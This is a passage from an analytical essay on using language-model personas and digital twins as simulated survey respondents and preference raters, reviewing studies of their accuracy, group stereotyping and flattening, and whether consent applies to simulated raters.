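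Personas are also hard to treat as a sample because they may not stay the same people. "A 30-year-old man" describes millions of men, and a model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, give the example of testing two health coaches on this persona. The model may continue as a serious athlete if the first coach talks about training in technical terms, and as someone who rarely exercises if the second keeps to generalities. If the second coach gets better ratings, the reason may be that it was talking to a man who is easier to please.

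The researchers check whether the simulated user stays the same across the two conditions by asking about something no coach could change, such as his race. If the answers differ between conditions, so do the users. The team found such shifts in several major model families. Adding details to the persona reduced the problem when they were relevant to the test, but less relevant details sometimes made it worse. In an ordinary preference comparison, the persona sees both answers at once, which removes the most obvious way for drift to favor one of them. Even so, members of a real population exist before anyone asks them a question, while the simulated man who compares two workout plans may not be the same man who later compares two recipes.

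### What has to match

A developer who can compare a panel's answers with some human answers can require a looser or closer match. The loosest match is in the overall share. If 54% of the population prefers A, about 54% of the panel should too. A closer match also requires the right share within each group.

A panel resembles a population more closely still if it also matches the spread of views within each group. For a single choice between two answers, the group's share already determines the spread, but this is not true of graded scales, written answers or combinations of questions. Suppose half of a group wants warnings on medical answers and half wants them on legal answers. These could be the same people or entirely different people, and an assistant that adapts to its users should treat the two cases differently. Rothschild and colleagues say simulated responses can sometimes approximate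 the shares on single questions while missing much of the variety among real people. They expect future tests to concentrate on relationships between answers.

The closest match is person by person, which is the goal of a digital twin. A panel that matches every individual also matches the population in every other respect, provided its groups have their true sizes. The reverse does not hold, as a small example shows.

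Suppose 80% of a population belongs to a majority in which 60% prefer answer A, and the other 20% to a minority in which 30% do. The overall share preferring A is then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%. The table compares this population with three simulated panels that match its group sizes but not its answers. The last two columns use the Bradley-Terry formula and the training objective described earlier, with a weak penalty ($\tau = 0.1$) and an assistant that starts out equally likely to give either answer.

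| | Majority preferring A | Minority preferring A | Overall | Reward gap | Trained odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real population | 60% | 30% | 54% | 0.16 | 5 to 1 |
| Minority given the majority's views | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.41 | 58 to 1 |
| Errors that cancel | 65% | 10% | 54% | 0.16 | 5 to 1 |
| Both groups exaggerated | 95% | 5% | 77% | 1.21 | 177,000 to 1 |

The panel that gives the minority the majority's views is off by six points overall and by thirty points for the minority. Training magnifies even the smaller error: the assistant would give answer B about one time in six if trained on accurate data, but gives it less than one time in fifty when trained on this panel. The damage would be worse if the developer trained a separate version for the minority, because that version would favor A even though 70% of the minority prefer B.

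When the errors cancel, checking the overall share reveals no problem, and a developer who trains one assistant for everybody gets the right result by luck. The errors stop cancelling if the mix of users changes. In a city where the minority makes up half the users, the true share is 45%, but this panel would put it at 37.5%. An assistant trained for the minority alone would prefer the right answer too strongly. With $\tau = 1$, which reproduces the raters' split, it would give A one time in ten instead of three times in ten.

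When the panel exaggerates both groups' preferences, a mild overall preference of 54% becomes a strong one of 77%, and an assistant trained on the panel almost never gives answer B. The survey firm Verasight found this kind of exaggeration in a test, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, in which a model exaggerated both sides of a question about zoning rules and produced almost no "don't know" responses.

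### An argument that depends on the facts

The most common argument from representation against simulated raters is roughly that a panel can stand in for a population only if it resembles that population, and simulated panels don't. This argument doesn't apply to rule labels, because a rater who checks whether an answer lists five artifacts doesn't need to resemble anybody. Preference estimates clearly do require some kind of resemblance. Whether simulated panels have it is a question of fact about particular models, and the answer can change.

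Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson's *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) makes the best case that models' misrepresentation of these groups won't change soon. In mid-2023, the researchers had four models play 16 identities and compared the results with answers from 3,200 people. They argue that the failures they found come from how developers train models. Online text rarely reveals who wrote it, so the writer of a passage containing a phrase like "blind person" may well be sighted. A model told to speak as a blind person will then tend to reproduce what other people write about blind people. They also argue that training rewards the most likely continuation, which wipes out less common views within a group.

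The point about authorship is persuasive. The one about likely continuations is weaker, because this kind of training works best when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 30% of writers hold a view, a perfectly trained model would express it 30% of the time. The later training on preference data is a more likely cause, since it can turn a 70–30 split into odds of thousands to one. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson themselves suspect that such tuning explains why the GPT models' answers varied especially little. But it can't be the whole explanation, because a model whose makers had filtered out moralizing answers also varied less than people do.

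On either account, the fault lies in the training, which developers can change. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson explicitly make no claim about models trained on data that link a text to its author's identity. Survey records contain that link, and *PLURAL* already builds preference data from them. Researchers have to measure how closely current models resemble a population. The argument's first premise might be false of next year's model, so the argument cannot show that simulated raters are unfit in principle.

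Some critics think there are limits that no engineering can remove. The psychologist Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, argues that a language model has no experiences or opinions, only statistics about text. The published version, *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, separates such conceptual limits from the technical ones that engineers can address. The lack of experiences and opinions matters a great deal to a psychologist who wants to know how minds work, but less for estimating preferences, since a spreadsheet can forecast an election without having political opinions.

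Lin also raises a practical dilemma that is harder to escape, which is that developers must check simulated answers against people's answers before generalizing from them, so the simulation hasn't really replaced the people. A developer can fairly reply that checking 200 questions might justify using the panel on 10,000 others, if the 10,000 are like the 200. But developers often want a simulated panel for questions that nobody has asked, and those may differ from the old ones in ways that matter. Hogg's point about random samples applies here too, because a good record on tested questions does not by itself carry over to untested ones. The objection is therefore more durable when stated as a claim that developers often can't know whether a panel resembles the population on the question at hand. Human answers can reduce that uncertainty, and statisticians have methods for using them to correct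 a simulated panel.

### What a persona prompt does to identity

A survey records a rater's religion as one variable among several. Raters choose answers for their own reasons, and an analyst may later find that those answers correlate with religion. With a persona prompt, the developer specifies the religion first and asks the model for the answer that follows from it. If the prompt contains little else, the model has to infer the answer almost entirely from group membership, as if membership caused it.

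Critics call this essentializing, which means treating a group as if all its members shared a fixed nature. It can produce absurd answers. When GPT-4 was prompted to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its response mentioned not being able to fully see "the images of crowds at the border". Few people with impaired vision would consider it the basis of their views on immigration, but the model used this detail because it was in the prompt.

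Lin recommends replacing a label like "Black woman" with a richer description, such as a young entrepreneur from Atlanta who cares about sustainable fashion. This helps, but whoever writes the description still decides which parts of a person's life are relevant. Demographic labels may be unnecessary when the aim is only to get a wide range of answers. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson prompted models with personality types, political leanings, astrological signs and invented personal details, and found that every model could reach its widest range without race, gender, age or disability.

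Part of this objection is about accuracy. Pollsters also predict opinions from age and race, and few people accuse them of essentialism, because in their models these traits change the probability of an answer without determining it. If 30% of minority personas chose A and 70% chose B, as in the example's real population, the panel would show the disagreement within the group. The charge of essentialism fits much better for the exaggerated panel, where nearly all personas with the same label give the same answer.

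People can object to a decision that treats them as instances of their group even when the facts about the group are correct. In the 1880s, as Chasalow and Levy recount, major American life insurers charged Black customers the same premiums as white customers for two-thirds of the benefit, citing census data that showed higher Black mortality. Activists answered that the end of slavery had broken the link between past and future death rates, and that equal treatment was a matter of right whatever the rates were.

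An assistant that adapts to its users can make the insurers' mistake even with perfect data. Suppose the panel correctly finds that 30% of the minority prefers A, and the developer therefore shows B to everyone in that group. Three in ten of them then get the answer they like less because of their group label. The developer could avoid this by asking each user which answer they prefer, which requires no persona.

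## How closely simulated respondents match real people

Most tests of simulated respondents use opinion surveys, because researchers can give a model a questionnaire that real people have already answered and compare the results. In the test that started the field, Argyle and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They wrote short descriptions of thousands of people who had taken part between 2012 and 2020 in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. GPT-3 used these descriptions to predict how each person had voted. About 90% of its predictions were right, according to the summary in Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026).

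Argyle and colleagues looked for a property they called "algorithmic fidelity". A model has it if it has learned how backgrounds and opinions go together in each part of a population, so that when given a description of a person, it produces the opinions of people like them. Voting is a fairly easy test, since anyone who knows which party an American supports can usually guess their vote. GPT-3 failed on independents, according to *AI-generated survey data*, an overview of these studies. Party labels are least useful for predicting how independents vote.

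Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, had ChatGPT 3.5 play various personas and rate their feelings toward social and political groups. The average ratings were close to the human ones, but the personas differed from one another far less than people do. When the researchers estimated how personal characteristics related to those feelings, 48% of the estimates were wrong, some with the wrong sign. The same prompt also gave different results over three months.

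### Overall shares

Simulated panels do best when they are judged only on the overall share of respondents giving each answer. González-Bustamante and Verelst (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, generated 189,696 synthetic profiles and compared their answers with a probability survey of Chileans. On questions about trust, accuracy was above 0.90, though it varied considerably between questions. The match was closest for respondents aged 45 to 59.

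A panel of Korean personas did much worse. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), the models Gemini and EXAONE answered questions from a national survey of media use, such as whether people watch streaming services or short videos. Their figures were off by 14 to 19 percentage points on average. The errors also differed between groups. Even excluding teenagers, whom the two datasets defined differently, the gap between Gemini's largest overestimate and largest underestimate was about 40 points.

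Simulated respondents seem to match real people more closely on questions that pollsters have asked often. In Verasight's test of digital twins, a system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval rating but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. A model trained on hundreds of news stories about a president's approval can give roughly the right number without simulating individual respondents.

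The Verasight researchers designed the Senate study to rule out that kind of memory. Five weeks before the November 2026 elections, they forecast 14 competitive Senate races. They drew 1,000 personas per state from a model of the electorate, which they had adjusted to fit the 2024 election results and Pew Research Center's figures on party identification, and had GPT-6 Sol estimate how each persona would vote. The forecasts missed the margin between the two main parties by an average of 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 points for polling averages from the same day. Both figures give extra weight to large misses. The forecasts had the right winner in 9 of the 14 races, and the polling averages had the right winner in 10.

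Verasight correctly concludes that synthetic samples did not match real polls, but the result is more favorable to them than that suggests, because the panel came within two points of the polls' accuracy without asking any voters about these races, and 14 races are too few to draw strong conclusions from the difference. However, the researchers used a great deal of information from real people to set up the panel. They also regard elections as arguably the best case for the method. Questions about how an assistant should answer rarely have a predictor as strong as party identification.

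The most impressive commercial result comes from a study that Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs posted in October 2025. According to Popular AI's *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (2026), the study used 57 US surveys in which 9,300 people had rated their willingness to buy new personal-care products. The researchers had the model react in words rather than give a number, then converted the words into ratings. The simulated shoppers reached about 90% of human survey reliability.

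The 90% compares the simulated panel's agreement with human scores to the agreement between two human panels. It isn't the share of purchases the model predicted correctly. If a company repeated one of these surveys with new people, the two sets of product scores wouldn't agree perfectly. If their correlation were 0.8, a simulated panel with 90% of that reliability would have a correlation of 0.72 with the human scores. That is good enough to help choose between products, although a panel can rank products correctly and still rate all of them too highly. Popular AI also points out that the human scores were answers to hypothetical questions rather than records of what people bought.

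This is probably the closest of the survey results to preference data, because the respondents judged a particular item instead of reporting a general attitude. It is also a reason not to generalize from political polls to every kind of judgment, since people may differ less by religion or party over toothpaste than over immigration.

Another consumer study, by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr, had less encouraging results. They ran the same survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, according to their research center's article *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026). They collected three human samples online and generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, for a total of 11,648 observations on 123 variables. When a model generated all its respondents from one simple prompt, the results passed 59% of the checks for consistency between waves. When it first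 generated a diverse set of personas and then expanded them into a larger sample, the results passed 86%, close to the 87% for the human samples.

The better procedure mostly made the simulated panel's results more consistent from one run to the next. Agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions. Getting the same result when rerunning a simulated panel is therefore not a sign of accuracy, just as 32 votes from one model should not be counted as 32 raters.

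### Differences between groups

In Verasight's first test, simulated answers to common political questions came within four points of the human figures overall. But the average error for subgroups was 10 points, and it reached 30 for the smallest, according to Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*. Many later studies have looked for the same problem.

In September 2026, Pew Research Center, a nonprofit polling organization, published one of the most prominent studies of this question, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* Smith and colleagues (2026) built digital twins and tested whether they could reproduce the results of high-quality polls. The twins gave poor estimates of public opinion, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. They also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal (Smith et al., 2026,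 chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*).

In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) tested the common hope that simulation could help with people whom pollsters struggle to reach. They had 18 models predict the policy opinions of respondents to the Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey. The models did better than random guessing, but they relied heavily on each person's party and made little accurate use of anything else. Accuracy fell substantially for rarer combinations such as Black Republicans, for whom partisan and racial stereotypes point in opposite directions.

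Researchers changed the order in which the prompt listed a simulated respondent's traits, without changing the wording or information. This alone could move the overall result by more than ten points. The order of questions affects real people's answers, but their opinions don't depend on whether a researcher lists their age or religion first. A developer could average the results over many orders, which would make the estimate more stable but not necessarily more accurate.

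Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, covering topics from health to crime. As a baseline, Ratto used a very crude rule that assigns the survey's average answer to every group. In the previous section's example, where 60% of the majority and 30% of the minority prefer answer A, this rule would put both groups at 54% and miss the minority by 24 points. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than the rule's. The models were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities, than for other people.

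This is strong evidence against using persona prompts to find out what different groups want, at least with the models and prompts that Ratto tried. It doesn't show that the models contain no information about these groups, because the survey average already comes from real human answers to the question, while the model has to produce both the average and the differences between groups.

### Flattening and exaggeration

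Critics accuse simulated panels of flattening groups and of exaggerating the differences between them. These sound like contradictory complaints, but they are compatible because the variation in a population's answers has two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance within groups} + \text{variance between groups}$$

The example from the previous section shows how one part can shrink while the other grows. A preference for answer A counts as 1 and a preference for B as 0. The table compares the real population with the panel that exaggerated both groups' preferences, in which 95% of the majority and 5% of the minority preferred A.

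| | Within groups | Between groups | Total | Share explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real population | 0.2340 | 0.0144 | 0.2484 | 6% |
| Both groups exaggerated | 0.0475 | 0.1296 | 0.1771 | 73% |

In the simulated panel, people in the same group hardly disagree, so the variance within groups falls by about 80%. The variance between groups is nine times as large as it should be. The simulation therefore understates disagreement among members of the minority and exaggerates how much the minority differs from the majority.

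*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared simulated answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models with real answers to ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. The models exaggerated the influence of demographics for nearly every combination of question and group. For example, political leaning explained only about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers.

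The overall distributions of simulated answers were reasonably accurate, but the gaps between groups were two to four times too large. A company that relied on the answers to choose which group to target would have picked the wrong one in half of the US cases and in most of the international ones.

The variation within groups shrinks partly because models give one answer too often. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compares Gemini and GPT-5-mini with survey respondents on ten questions. On every question, the most popular option made up a larger share of each model's answers than of the human ones. For the question about interest in politics, the top option made up 35% of the human answers, 80% of Gemini's and 89% of GPT-5-mini's. The models sometimes erred in opposite directions, as when Gemini's personas reported less trust in other people than the real respondents did and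 GPT-5-mini's reported more.

In their 2023 tests, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that the models' answers varied too little. They also found that, for several identities, the answers were more like outsiders' imitations of the group than like what its members wrote about themselves. The outsiders were participants who answered as members of a group they didn't belong to. A simulated panel can therefore misportray a group even if it produces the right amount of disagreement.

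Some researchers instead use "flattening" to mean that the gaps between groups are too small. The evidence for this is less consistent. In the Senate test, GPT-6 Sol usually got the direction of the differences between groups right but understated their size. THESEUS put every party group too close to an even split, so its errors were larger within the groups (10 to 14 points) than overall (6.6 points). *Necessary for What?* (2026) also reports that models made groups look more alike than they are, especially for religion and ethnic origin.

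A simulated panel can err in opposite directions on different topics, such as bank regulation and religion, overstating the differences between people on one and understating them on the other. Ratto found both errors, depending on the topic. The studies disagree about which topics produce which error. In *Necessary for What?*, models preserved differences in people's circumstances but lost or reversed differences in their attitudes, whereas Ratto's models erased differences in some circumstances, such as access to services.

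The source of the personas may matter too. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) compares the differences between countries in human and simulated surveys. Two sets of personas made the countries too similar, while a set based on culture made them slightly too different. A developer therefore can't correct a simulated panel by increasing or reducing every difference by a fixed amount, and needs human answers to find out whether each difference is too large or too small.

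Ordinary accuracy scores barely change when differences between countries are erased, because most disagreement lies within countries rather than between them. In the same study, the researchers deliberately blurred the differences between countries in real answers to the World Values Survey. At one setting, only a third of the original divergence was left, yet by a standard measure of distance from the real answers, the error was less than 2% as large as a typical model's.

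### Individuals and their digital twins

A digital twin contains much more information than a list of demographic traits, so it ought to match a real person more closely. Park and colleagues (2024) reported the most encouraging result, using GPT-4o and interviews with 1,052 people. The overview *AI-generated survey data* gives the twins' normalized accuracy on the General Social Survey as 0.85. This is their accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency when they answered the same questions again two weeks later. If someone repeated 80% of their answers, a twin with this score would get 68% of them right. The interviews gave no advantage in predicting how people behaved in economic games.

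*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a larger study at Columbia Business School, found almost no benefit from the extra information. It used a public dataset with about 128,000 characters of information on each of 1,784 people, including personality tests and financial decisions. GPT-4.1 received all this information, and both it and the real people answered 164 new questions on subjects such as fake news and job applications. InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on digital twins, gives the study's main figures.

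| Information given to the model | Accuracy (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Everything known about the person | 0.748 |
| 14 demographic items | 0.746 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 |

The twins' accuracy of 0.748 was only slightly higher than the 0.734 the model reached without any information about the person it was simulating. Correlation is a better test of whether a twin captures what sets one person apart from another. The average correlation between twins and their originals was 0.197, compared with 0.145 for the model that had only demographics, so the additional data helped a little. Olivier Toubia, one of the researchers, compared the strength of the twins' correlation to that between height and intelligence.

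The twins were consistently more rational than people on questions with logical traps, more inclined to say that others can be trusted, and more accepting of targeted advertising and hiring by algorithm. If the same tendencies affect judgments of AI answers, a panel of twins could make the public look more comfortable with an assistant's use of personal data than it is. The twins were most accurate for people with higher education, high incomes and moderate views, even though each twin had detailed information about the person it simulated.

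It is unclear why the two studies differ so much. They use different measures, and dividing a score by people's own consistency raises it, but the questions may matter more. An interview about someone's life and politics probably contains strong hints about their answers to a general social survey, but a person's record of financial decisions may be little help in predicting which headline they would share. Preference data could resemble either case. A person's stated wish for short answers helps predict many of their choices, but not their choice between two equally short answers.

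Simulated respondents based on demographics alone are limited partly because people who share the same demographics can disagree. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, cite earlier work in which people with identical basic demographics showed only moderate agreement in their opinions. If two 40-year-old women with the same education and income disagree, a model given only those facts must be wrong about at least one of them, unless it gives a probability rather than an answer.

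Chen and colleagues allowed for this by comparing the models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with each combination of traits. On the US questions, the best result for a model was a tie with the table. On the international questions, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table. Like Ratto's average, a lookup table needs human answers to the question, so it can't replace a model on a question nobody has asked. But the comparison shows that the models did not capture even what demographics can predict.

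Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues propose an explanation for why personas still help in some studies. Without a persona, a model tends to give the majority's answer. That answer is already right for nearly everyone when people agree, so adding personal details can only make the model less accurate. The details are more useful when people are divided, because the majority's answer is then wrong for many of them and the details can shift the model away from it. The researchers designed a test of this hypothesis with six models and four surveys from the United States and Germany.

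The accuracy of simulated respondents also depends on which details a persona includes. In earlier research, irrelevant facts, such as a favorite color, reduced accuracy on some objective tasks by up to 30 points. In another study, a person's three most relevant past opinions worked as well as a long profile that combined demographics and ideology with 16 random opinions. For preference data, this suggests asking a real rater for a few judgments of similar answers instead of collecting a life history.

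### Newer models and interested parties

So far, these problems have persisted as models have improved. Chen and colleagues found that the larger models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest one. THESEUS did no better with newer models or a live news feed. Shor and colleagues found that bigger models were generally more accurate, but accuracy improved too slowly over time to suggest that further development alone would solve the problem. GPT-6 Sol, the newest model named in these tests, still understated the differences between groups.

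One reason may be that developers train assistants to give one good answer, which can make them worse at representing people who disagree. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues describe research that compared models before and after training to follow instructions. The models were better at reproducing a divided population's answers before this training, and better after it when most people agreed. If so, models trained specifically to predict survey responses could do better, and Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to demographic prompts for this reason.

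Anthis and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in a position paper, *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They name five obstacles, including bias and a lack of diversity, and argue that researchers can make progress on all of them. They already recommend simulations for pilot studies and exploratory work, where a researcher can follow up a promising result with real participants. Most of the failures above don't rule out these uses. For example, a simulated panel can help find a confusing question even if researchers shouldn't trust its estimate of what Black Republicans think.

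Many of the organizations that run these tests have a stake in the outcome. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits from finding that simulated ones are worse. Pew doesn't sell surveys, but its reputation rests on interviews, and Deane (2026) states in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* that it does not use AI to model public opinion. Courtney Kennedy, who leads Pew's work on methods, raises an objection that doesn't depend on accuracy. In a Pew question-and-answer page, she allows that AI may imitate people's answers more accurately in time, but says that the point of polling is to ask real people.

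Sellers of simulated panels have an interest in showing that they match real people closely. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2* reports an average error of 3.3 points across more than 40 studies, compared with 5 to 6 points for typical online panels of volunteers. In one example, the 2024 presidential election, its twins gave Trump 49.2% and he received 49.9%. That result is hard to evaluate without knowing whether the company fixed its forecast before the votes were counted. YouGov (2026) has an interest in both methods, since it polls real people and promotes digital twins built from what it knows about them.

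The results can still be right despite these interests. Verasight published the figures that allow a more generous reading of its Senate test, and university researchers with no panel to sell have found similar errors within groups. The favorable commercial results deserve more caution, mainly because a company can choose which of its tests to publicize.

### Preference comparisons

Opinion surveys are only indirect evidence about preference datasets, because comparing two answers is a different task from reporting an attitude. The most direct evidence comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which 530 people from 52 countries who had contributed to PRISM two years earlier talked with four versions of an AI assistant without knowing which was which. Two versions were trained further on PRISM preferences, one had a description of the user in its prompt, and one was a standard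 model. Participants ranked the four after each set of conversations.

The researchers then had GPT-4o play each participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographics, a description of their values and their own account of how an AI should behave. That account was two years old, but 92% of participants said it still reflected their preferences. In one condition, GPT-4o read the person's real conversations and ranked the assistants. In the other, which is closer to how developers use simulated users, it talked to the assistants itself before ranking them.

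The simulation matched the preferences of the whole group very well, with a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 between the simulated and human overall scores for the four assistants. But a high correlation is easy to get with only four assistants, and GPT-4o reversed the order of the top two when it read the real conversations. People only slightly preferred one of those two to the other, so this isn't a serious failure. A developer who used the simulation to choose one assistant for everybody would at least have picked one of the two that people liked best.

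The results were much worse for individuals. The table shows how often each method identified the participant's favorite assistant and how well it reproduced their full ranking, on a scale where 0 is the average for random rankings and 1 is perfect agreement.

| | Favorite identified | Agreement on full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 0 |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 32% | 0.11 |
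| GPT-4o after reading the person's conversations | 40% | 0.22 |
| The person's own ratings | 69% | 0.57 |

The last row compares two answers from the same person, who rated each assistant from 0 to 100 and also ranked all four. The two answers agreed on which assistant was best only 69% of the time, so no simulation could be expected to reach 100%. This ceiling is probably a little high, because people gave both answers in the same session and would likely be less consistent a week later. Even so, GPT-4o improved on guessing by only about a third as much as the human figure did when it could read the conversations, and by about a sixth as much when it couldn't.

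*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) offers a reason why a simulation can match a group's average judgment while misjudging individual members. Estimating the average is easier than reproducing the whole range of judgments within the group. Errors about individuals can cancel out in the average, so they matter less for a single assistant that serves everyone than for one that adapts to each user.

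Some of GPT-4o's errors don't cancel out, because they all point the same way. An assistant's position on the screen influenced its judgments much more than people's. Randomizing the positions, as Kirk and colleagues did, can reduce the effect on the overall result, but the bias still adds noise to each judgment. The simulated users also talked about different subjects from the real users, and were far more alike than real users were. A developer who lets them write the prompts for a preference dataset will collect judgments on a narrower set of questions than people ask.

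In other respects, GPT-4o's ratings resembled people's, favoring longer answers and sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) about as strongly. But when GPT-4o held its own conversations, it gave less credit than people did to assistants that acted like a friend. Some developers might welcome this difference, because Kirk and colleagues worry about the long-term effects of training assistants to seek relationships with users. A developer who keeps it for that reason is setting a rule for how an assistant should behave and is no longer estimating what people prefer.

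## Who can consent when the rater is simulated

Better models may eventually fix most of the errors described so far, but one objection to simulated raters, the lack of consent, does not depend on accuracy. Even if a simulated panel predicted every South African adult's choices perfectly, a critic could object that no South African had agreed to take part.

In *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) report versions of this objection from 19 researchers who study people through long interviews. Each researcher recreated an interview from one of their own projects, with GPT-4 playing the participant, and compared the result with a transcript of the real conversation. They were surprised at first by how much GPT-4 repeated of what their participants had said. After more questions they noticed what was missing, and most advised against using a model as the main source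 of data. Kapania and colleagues list the loss of participants' consent and agency as one of six fundamental limitations of the method.

Part of the problem is that a simulated participant rarely refuses to answer. A researcher whom the study calls Sophia asked a gig worker about a sensitive subject and could tell that he knew more than he wanted to say. A model playing him might have answered anyway. Human participants also reject a question's premise. Daria had assumed ride-hailing apps gave drivers too little information, until some drivers told her they had all they needed. The model seldom pushed back like this unless prompted. Laila worried about the people whose stories the model had learned from, and compared using those stories to making AI art from artists' work without their permission.

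These are the views of a small group, mostly academics, about one model from 2024, and being interviewed is much more demanding than choosing between two answers. But they include two separate complaints, that the simulated rater can't refuse and that nobody asked the real people behind it for consent. Whether either is a good reason to reject simulated raters depends on what consent is for.

### What consent is for

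The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* discusses seven rationales for requiring consent in medicine and research, and raises objections to each. For raters, consent has three main functions. It helps protect them from harm, gives them control over their own lives, and authorizes acts that would otherwise wrong them.

A rater who learns that a task involves descriptions of violence can turn it down, and usually knows better than the developer how much the material would upset them. But people's control over what they agree to matters even when refusing would harm them. Doctors may not give a blood transfusion to a competent adult Jehovah's Witness who refuses it on religious grounds, even if the patient could die without it. Similarly, a rater doesn't need a good reason to decline to compare answers about abortion.

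Faden and Beauchamp (1986) give the classic account of authorization in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, where they distinguish authorizing an act from merely going along with it. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal has not given permission for it, and patients often submit to doctors in the same way. Someone who authorizes an act transfers their authority to the person carrying it out and accepts some responsibility for the result.

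Faden and Beauchamp also separate real authorization from consent that satisfies an institution's rules. In their example, a 19-year-old carefully considers and agrees to donate a kidney to her twin sister in a state where people can't consent to surgery until they are 21. She has authorized the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. The opposite is probably more common online, where people click "I agree" under terms they haven't read, which may satisfy the rules without authorizing much.

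Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, start from duties instead. People normally have a duty not to cut one another open, and a patient who agrees to surgery waives that duty for a particular operation. *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* (2008), a review of the book, explains that the standard of consent depends on what the patient is waiving, so open-heart surgery requires a higher standard than checking a pulse. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, similarly describes consent as releasing people from duties. Others hold that authorization is the basic meaning of consent, as does Bioethics Today's *The Idea of a “Standard View” of Informed Consent*. The two views agree about simulated raters, but the one based on duties offers a useful test, because anyone who says that consent is missing should be able to name the duty it would have waived.

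Unless language models have interests of their own, which is a separate question, a simulated rater has no welfare for consent to protect and no life to control. It also has no authority to transfer, and nobody owes it a duty that it could waive. A developer therefore doesn't need to ask a *PERSONA* profile for permission before running it.

The platform in *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) lets researchers remove the consent section from a questionnaire before digital twins fill it in. This is the right way to treat that section, because a twin's "yes" would only be a forecast that the original person would agree. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, and it is different from the person's actual agreement.

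A digital twin's consent would probably also be a bad forecast of the person's own. In the Columbia study *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, people and their twins rated how far each of six scenarios violated privacy. Every twin gave the lowest possible rating to the three scenarios without tracking or targeting based on past behavior. For the other three, the correlation between people's ratings and their twins' was near zero, and the twins gave lower ratings on average. The twins ranked the six scenarios in roughly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.88. A developer could therefore use twins to learn which practices people mind most, but not which people would object, as consent requires.

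### The people behind a persona

The people whose words and answers go into a persona have rights, even though they aren't the raters. The largest group is everyone whose writing was used to train the model. Most of them never agreed to this use, except perhaps by accepting a website's terms. Deleting an old post won't remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

People who write public text may have meant it for a particular setting. *Real Risks of Fake Data* (Whitney and Norman, 2024) cites research arguing that developers can hardly distinguish such text from text meant for any use. A widow who describes her grief on a public support forum is unlikely to have meant it for a model that plays a widow. This objection is serious, but it applies equally to the assistant being trained, which learned from the same text even if the developer hires 1,000 human raters. The objection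 therefore can't show that simulated raters are worse than human ones.

Whitney and Norman's main concern is that synthetic data can be used to get around consent. Their example is face recognition. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has relied on its power to police deceptive business practices. Its settlements with companies such as the photo-storage firm Everalbum have required them to delete improperly collected data and the models trained on it. To use this remedy, the FTC needs people whose consent the company lacked and records that link their data to the model. If a company trains on artificial faces, the FTC may have neither. Yet artificial faces also derive from real people, as when Microsoft made a set of 100,000 from 511 scans.

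Preference data involve a longer chain. The interview with the nurse in Durban shapes her twin, the twin's choices train a reward model, and the reward model's scores train an assistant. If the nurse withdraws, the developer can delete her transcript in seconds. Removing her influence from the two trained models would probably mean retraining them, which the developer could do only if somebody had recorded which labels came from her twin. The risk to her is smaller than with a face, because a choice between two answers identifies a person much less, but keeping such records is still an easy precaution.

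Regulators can also act against harm without showing that consent was missing. The FTC brought an unfair-practices action against the drugstore chain Rite Aid over a biased face-recognition system that falsely flagged people in protected groups as likely criminals. Whitney and Norman warn that the limits of this power are unclear, but in principle it could apply to an assistant that harmed its users, whether people or simulated raters had rated its answers.

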